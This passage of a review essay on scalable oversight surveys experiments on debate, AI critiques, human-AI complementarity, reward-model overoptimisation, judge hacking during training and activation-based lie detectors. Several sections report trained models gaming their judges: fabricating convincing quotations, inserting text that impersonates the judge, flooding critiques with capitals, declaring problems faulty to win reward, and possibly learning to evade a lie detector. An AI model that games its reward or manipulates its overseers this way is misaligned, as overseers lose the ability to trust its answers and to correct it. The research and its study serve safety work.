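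That strategy can produce impressive scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and guesses among four options on the rest, while the AI gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores about 55 and the AI scores 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the AI on the other 60, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76. These numbers are close to the exam results, even though the person has checked none of the AI's answers. A later AI that also knew those 40 answers would score 76 alone, so working with the person would no longer raise the score.

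### Whether critiques keep up with answers

To help people do more than copy its answers, an assistant has to show them specific errors. Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead readers, and people with critiques also found these flaws 50% more often.

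Saunders and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising their own work. So their skill at criticism kept up with their skill at writing convincing answers, as AI-assisted oversight requires. The trend was similar but less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, where a critique had to name a wrong digit and correct it.

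In a second, less reassuring comparison, Saunders and colleagues measured models' ability to detect a flawed answer separately from their ability to explain the flaw, since a model can sometimes do the first without the second. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. The overseer could still ask such a model whether an answer is flawed, but would have to trust a "yes" that came without an explanation.

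In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues studied CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in computer code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. When a critic of this kind reports more problems, it catches more real bugs but also invents more false ones, which a human reviewer could in principle remove.

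### People as judges of debates

Early tests of debate with human judges gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues recount that in 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, as in the later experiments with model judges.

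Carro and colleagues tested a different kind of gap in several experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and both sides relied on knowledge from the model's training. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also accept that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each person chose between two claims, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again.

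Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), although it made people more confident.

The gain from debate looks larger than it was because the judges began below 50%. If they had all ignored their earlier beliefs and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, and that rise would have been more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started at about 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. When Carro and colleagues asked other judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which could have been chance.

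Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Of all the judges who had read a debate on the claim in question, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so an overseer who could leave the other cases undecided would make fewer mistakes but judge far fewer cases. When several people's verdicts were combined by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

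The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |

Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to learn much from them, and the small open models may be too weak to follow the arguments (one of them got much worse). But people benefited, even though they presumably faced the widest gap. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly and people differ from models in more than ability.

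A simpler explanation is that the larger models could already recall most of the facts. A person who ignored the debate and copied GPT-5.2's first answer would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than the people who judged the debates. These people therefore recovered only a small part of the models' knowledge. This doesn't make debate useless, because it is meant for cases in which the overseer cannot safely copy an AI.

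### Arguments designed to exploit biases

Irving and Askell had warned that debaters might learn to exploit the biases of human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how effective such arguments are. AI debaters accused different suspects in short detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side used a technique aimed at a particular bias, such as repeating an early framing of the case, using professional-sounding jargon, speaking at greater length or slipping in a logical fallacy. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

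Each of 369 people judged one debate. Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. An accusation that would persuade 50% of judges in a plain debate would persuade about 59% if the accusing side used a technique and about 41% if the other side did. The separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

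Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. Other attempts might have more, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the techniques themselves and did not let a model search for what works best on people or adapt its arguments to a particular judge.

The order in which the two sides spoke mattered even more than the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, so that side had almost no overall advantage in these debates. The stories were hard because the innocent suspect was always the one that earlier readers had accused most often.

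Noticing the manipulation may protect judges. People who correctly identified the manipulating side agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, only 30% identified it, even when Liu and colleagues asked them directly after the verdict. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other considerations, such as motive. Directing judges toward physical evidence might therefore help, but the difference may also arise because careful readers are more likely to cite it.

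### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

Overseers in debate experiments usually don't know which answer the AI favours. Overseers in practice often will, because they have to check the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them. Each question had two options, and the questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

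In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%. But they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both options. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, but this half was more often right than the other when the AI's original answer was wrong.

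Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the AI's original mistake. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions works when a model is confused, but it would fail if the model's mistakes were consistent with one another or if the model could keep a false story consistent.

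The second experiment gave people better conditions. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent up to about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For example, when GPT-4 had chosen between two Lojban translations of a sentence, one suggestion was to look up the verb in each. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

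People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Paying a bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that each detail people confirmed in the explanation also made them more confident in its conclusion. If an explanation contains nine true statements and one false one, someone who checks only a few of them will probably be reassured.

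Ten more people researched the questions with no AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back. In the version of the study published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stressed that their null results apply only to these simple methods and provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general.

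### When the AI alone is better than the person

When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. A person who overrules the AI therefore does better than the AI alone only if they are right in more than half of those cases. This becomes harder as AI gets more accurate.

Past research fits this reasoning. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the review, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The pair usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Working together made decisions less accurate but improved content creation, and oversight consists mostly of decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and Vaccaro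 and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among those from the last two years of that period.

People can still be useful alongside a more accurate AI if the two make different mistakes. When a combination of people and AI is more accurate than either alone, researchers call it complementarity. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved it on a realistic task, checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model for factual errors. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

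Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human verdict otherwise. This left 280 sentences for people to judge. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences and people were right on 71.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The arrangement worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people.

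The researchers then gave people help from the same AI, in nine different forms. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the search results and selected quotations without a conclusion was the only form that helped without doing harm. Where the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority vote of people who had the evidence.

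Later attempts on a wider range of tasks were less successful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on knowledge questions, long texts and the detection of deception. The AI scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. Combining their answers by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence did not identify those items well. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

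Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people, much as amplification would. This seemed to help with tasks that had separate pieces, such as a factual search, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden aim, the model produced subquestions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so nobody had to answer that question.

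### Telling useful help from deference

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether people still catch an AI's errors when they have its help. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive conversations and dangerous plans by AI agents. Majority verdicts from unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct verdict whenever either was right would have given 78% accuracy.

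With one kind of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people made different mistakes. The table splits the results by whether Sonnet's own answer was right. The last column shows what overall accuracy would be with an AI that is right 95% of the time, if people's accuracy in the two middle columns stayed the same.

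| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Overall | Overall with a 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 74% |
| People with candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 80% |
| Copying the AI | 100% | 0% | 65.3% | 95% |

People corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors without help and 20.6% with it. This assistance slightly lowered overall accuracy with Sonnet, but with the more accurate AI it would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points, even though people would still catch fewer of the AI's errors with help than without it. A rising gain from assistance may therefore simply mean that people are copying a more accurate AI.

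A second kind of help, which split the task into parts, had a similar effect with Google's Gemini. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points, but people corrected 21.8% of Gemini's errors instead of 36.2%. In one set of plans, unaided people missed about 10% of those that were unsafe and described in detail, while people with the two kinds of help missed about 19% and 15%.

These comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. Also, the assistants could not search the web, while the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for comparison could on two of the eight sets of tasks. But Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance. When they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

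Useful help should raise people's accuracy on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Verdicts and candidate answers mostly failed to do this. Three kinds of help that leave the person something to judge did better or at least did no harm: critiques that point to a checkable flaw, arguments for both sides, and evidence without a conclusion.

### What a much stronger assistant could change

Sandwiching requires either experts who are better than the model or known answers, so suitable tasks become scarcer as models improve. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of questions from their attempts to combine verdicts because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty datasets and rejected many because models were nearly perfect on them. Current AI still makes many mistakes on the remaining tasks, so the results may overstate how much people could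 add on other tasks.

None of these experiments gave the same people increasingly capable assistants. Saunders and colleagues varied the size of the critic, but they used models from 2022 and tested them mainly on summaries that a careful reader could check. The later studies used more capable assistants on different tasks with different participants, so nobody can compare their results to find a level of capability at which help stops working.

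Most trials were also short, and an experiment of an hour or two cannot show how trust would change over months of mostly correct advice. Experience can also change the outcome. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with raters who had more practice, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. The raters had improved while the assistant stayed the same, but future assistants will improve much faster than the people using them.

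The assistants were also cooperative. They argued for false answers or used manipulative techniques only when researchers told them to. Like the debaters in the experiments with model judges, they had not been trained to convince their judges.

Finally, errors become harder to study as they become rarer. GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, so the 106 participants made 1,272 judgements of wrong answers. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, collecting that many would take about 127,000 judgements in total, or more than 42,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Researchers can plant errors instead, as Saunders and colleagues did with misleading summaries. But people wrote those summaries, and a much stronger model's errors may be harder to recognise.

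## What happens when a model is trained against a weaker judge

None of the assistants described so far had been trained against their judges. When developers use a judge's verdicts as a reward, the model makes thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whatever the judge approves, whether or not it is correct. A judge that made few mistakes before the model was trained can make many afterwards, even though the judge has not changed.

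Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly. The judge approves all 60 correct answers and rejects 38 of the 40 wrong ones. On the other two, the model declares the problem faulty and answers an easier version, and the judge approves. The judge is right 98% of the time. But on the problems the model cannot solve, declaring the problem faulty is the only response that earns a reward, so training makes it more common. If the model ends up doing this on all 40, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. If the trick is easier than solving problems, it may replace some of the correct answers too.

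Models can learn tricks that fool a judge from relatively few problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their mathematics problems for training, models trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while those trained to please a judge lost less of their reward. Their explanation is that one trick may fool a judge on many questions, while different problems require different mathematical skills.

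### The rise and fall of a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a model can optimise an imperfect reward before the results get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then optimised language models to score well with the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

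One way they applied this pressure was to have a language model write n answers and keep the one that the smaller reward model liked best. As n grows, the chosen answers differ more from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues measured the difference as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is about 1.2 when n is 10 and 2.4 when n is 1,000. The gold score followed the curve

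$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β is how quickly the harm builds up. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks 1.25 points above its starting level at a distance of 2.5, and the gain is gone at a distance of 5. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

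Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer and gain more. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the two reward models' scores was also nearly the same, so the larger model exploited the reward about as much as the smaller one. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could.

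Random errors in the reward cannot alone explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is false, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality falls only if optimisation reaches kinds of answers that the reward model misjudges. For example, if longer answers are better throughout its training data, the reward model may keep favouring length even when answers are far too long.

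Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new human ratings as the model changes and retraining the reward model on them. The reinforcement-learning formula predicts that dividing a distance d into k equal stages, and retraining after each one, raises the final score by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the overseer can still judge the new answers. Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have found the same shape of curve when training language models directly on preferences.

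### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A stand-in for human judgement cannot show whether a trained model will fool real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 freelancers, who checked answers about long stories, and 10 students, who checked computer programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF made people approve the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how often those outputs were correct. People also approved more of the wrong ones:

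| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable quotations and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests of their own. In one example, a faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's faulty program had passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its faults were easier to spot.

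However, problems with the experiment make these results hard to interpret. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the model saw only the beginning of each story (about a tenth of the average length). In roughly 87% of cases, this part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward only plausible-sounding arguments, not correctness.

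Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, which used the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and supplied the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They noted that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate.

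The ICLR Blogposts article leaves little reason to think ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as the original figures suggest. But the flawed set-up still shows that when the judge cannot recognise a correct answer, a model can learn mainly to persuade. An overseer far less capable than the model could be in a similar position even with all the text available.

### Adding a critic during training

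A critic might warn the judge about such tricks. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker of the two for most of the training.

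In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, a critic first told the judge what was wrong with the solution and received the rest of the reward, which would be 0.25 if the solver won six votes. The same model trained as both solver and critic. A third version rewarded the solver using the true answers, to show how well it could do with perfect oversight.

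| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

With the judge alone as the baseline and true answers as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the run with true answers. But the whole gap is less than five points, so if debate's peak had been one point lower, the figure would have been 23%. The 45% estimate is also based on only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

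The results after accuracy peaks matter more, because on tasks without known answers developers cannot see the peak and so do not know when to stop training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, both accuracy and the judge's reliability held up for much longer.

The baseline solver's main trick was to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge also became less careful, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with a critic did not impersonate anyone, but they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

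Some of the extra stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver would probably have taken longer to exploit the judge even with a useless critic. But slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak, and preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn did no better than the baseline. By contrast, in Arcadia Alignment's experiments without training, choosing the most effective critique made almost no difference.

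### A weaker judge and one more reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, training against the weakened judge produced a solver almost as accurate as one trained against the normal judge with only a critic. The solver's reply didn't help the normal judge, apparently because the critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

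More debate can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, at least on these problems. But the arguments got worse, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the solver replying with accusations in capital letters. The test also cannot distinguish a limit set by the judge's ability from one set by the capability gap between judge and solver, because weakening the judge while the solver stays the same changes both.

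In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak as before. This is mildly reassuring about debate with a model that starts out uncooperative, but a model would probably drop an instruction more easily than an aim it had learned in training.

### When the critic exploits the judge

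Debate gives the judge some protection from the solver, but the critic also benefits from fooling the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Even then, the critic's attacks used bold type, capitals and emphatic claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, and harder problems are likely to need longer explanations.

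A critic may also be able to classify a solution correctly but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that critics learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critics to learn from. If so, more capable critics would not remove the bottleneck.

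Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who saw critics exploit the judge throughout training while the solver's accuracy continued to rise. The critics learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, they first agreed that a solution looked right, then attacked it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

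The solver could still improve because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Rejecting too many solutions therefore does less damage than approving wrong ones, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often. If the critic eventually becomes equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions, the reward no longer favors correct ones and the solver can't learn from it.

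The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the starting model |
| Problems | Competition-style, with much room to improve | Easier, and nearly solved at the start |
| Limit on private reasoning | None reported | 768 tokens |
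| Limit on critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Judge's reliability | Held up | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues stress the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve and check most of the problems in their experiment, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. But critique length may matter just as much, because a 768-token limit allows critiques roughly four times as long as a 150-word limit. Critics with the 768-token limit behaved like the unrestricted critics in Kenton and colleagues' early runs. The stronger judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment also resisted for longer.

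### Whether the judge or the gap matters more

Neither experiment can show whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its ability relative to the model in training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training two small models against judges of different strengths. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of a set of school-level word problems, respectively. The eight judges came from four model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge, with two to four training runs for each.

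The judges saw a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and had to reply "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

Weak judges approve many wrong answers even before training, so Wang measured how far training raised that rate toward its maximum:

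$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is its value before training. If the rate rises from 16% to 47%, for example, h is 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. Wang recorded how many training steps h took to reach 0.3 and the value at which it later settled. Wang measured a judge's ability by how often it scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one. A judge that guessed would do so 50% of the time.

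| Trained model | Judge | Judge's initial ability | Steps until h reached 0.3 | Later level of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 74% | 14 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 84% | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 89% | 49 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 68% | 17 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 81% | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 87% | 45 | 0.41 |

If the gap between judge and model were decisive, a judge further ahead of the model should resist for longer. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and both showed the opposite. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, by both parameter count and measured skill. Yet the 3B judge gave way about 2.6 times sooner and ended up accepting far more wrong answers. The other comparison, between the 1.5B judge paired with the 0.5B model and the 3B judge paired with the 1.5B model, had a similar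 result.

Both comparisons amount to upgrading the model and the judge together. The judge's lead shrank, but oversight became more robust because the judge was better. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation of AI judges the next, but less so for human oversight, because human ability stays about the same.

Making only the trained model larger had mixed effects. Against the 3B judge, the larger model took longer to reach an h of 0.3. Against the 7B judge, the two sizes showed no clear difference at that level, but the larger model reached 0.5 about twice as soon. Gao and colleagues had also found that the quality of the reward model mattered more than the size of the language model. Each study tested only two sizes of trained model, so neither can rule out a threshold beyond which a more capable model exploits the same judge much more. Wang cites Pan and colleagues (2022),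 who found such sudden changes in other settings.

The evidence that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model is suggestive at best. Across all 12 combinations, final h was clearly lower with better judges (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, but there were too few data to show that the two correlations differed. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. A judge's ability on ordinary answers was also an imperfect predictor of how well it would resist exploitation. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters facing the smaller model, h settled at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, although their initial abilities were all between 83% and 89%.

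The study also barely tests the case that matters most for scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The one exception, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, could solve the problems about as well as the 1.5B model it judged. It did no worse than the 1.5B judge, but both ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so any difference between them would have been hard to detect. Wang's judges also could not reason before answering, and Wang used only one kind of task and chose some of the measures after seeing part of the results.

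Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, and it fell sharply against weak judges. In the studies by Gao and Kenton and their colleagues, by contrast, models first improved and then got worse. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of using judges, the larger model gained about 5 points, so the judges had prevented its progress. The smaller model showed no clear gain.

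A better judge may only delay the problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If so, a more capable judge can support more useful training, but ability alone cannot make a judge safe to optimise against indefinitely.

### Looking for lies inside the model

The methods so far rely on what a model writes. Another way to help a weak overseer is to examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They trained a simple detector on a model's internal activations while it processed truthful and deceptive responses. During labelling, responses that the detector flagged went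 to a simulated expert who preferred the truth, and the rest went to a cheap simulated labeller who usually preferred a lie.

The labels came from a formula. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance of preferring an undetected lie to the truth was therefore

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

For a detected lie, the chance was 12%. Training on these labels can favour the lies that the detector misses, so even a detector that catches 99% of the lies in the training data can leave many in the trained model's responses. With such a detector, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The decline with model size was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and less certain when it caught fewer.

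Oversight improved with scale, partly because larger models' internal activity made deception easier to detect. The detector uses the overseen model's own knowledge, so it can improve as the model does, even if the labeller does not. However, when the detector missed at least a fifth of lies, larger reward models learned the labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately. Larger models also deceived less often before reinforcement learning began, which offset this effect. The fall from 34% to 14% therefore reflects more honest starting models as well as better oversight.

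The detector's training data also has to match the task. When it did, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful responses from a large Llama model and 1.9% from a large Qwen model. Detectors trained on other data wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At the higher rates, the expert would have to read a large share of the honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that rejecting everything the detector flagged worked about as well as sending it to an expert, at least when false alarms were rare.

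They kept the detector out of the reward, because models can learn to evade a detector when training penalises them for triggering it. They also kept the trained models fairly close to the originals, so models trained longer or more aggressively might still learn to evade the detector. A capable judge could have caught every lie in the test by reading the conversation.

A lie detector can only help if the model represents its answer as false. Wen and colleagues used a similar detector. It was nearly perfect at finding faults that a model had learned to insert deliberately, but little better than guessing at finding wrong programs from their RLHF-trained model. That model may not have represented its programs as wrong.

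## Training strong models on weaker models' labels

Like lie detectors, weak-to-strong training uses what the overseen model already knows. A strong "student" model learns from the labels of a weaker "teacher", which stands in for a human overseer. Unlike debate or critiques, this method doesn't improve the overseer's judgement. It relies on what the student learned in pre-training, the first phase of training, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. The labels then only have to show the student which task the overseer wants it to do.

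In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that can write complicated programs. Such a model should also have some idea whether a program follows the user's instructions, even if the user cannot tell.

### The first results

The experiments took place at OpenAI in 2023. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest. They tried 22 language benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which reply people prefer. Students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance to a student trained on correct labels, varied widely:

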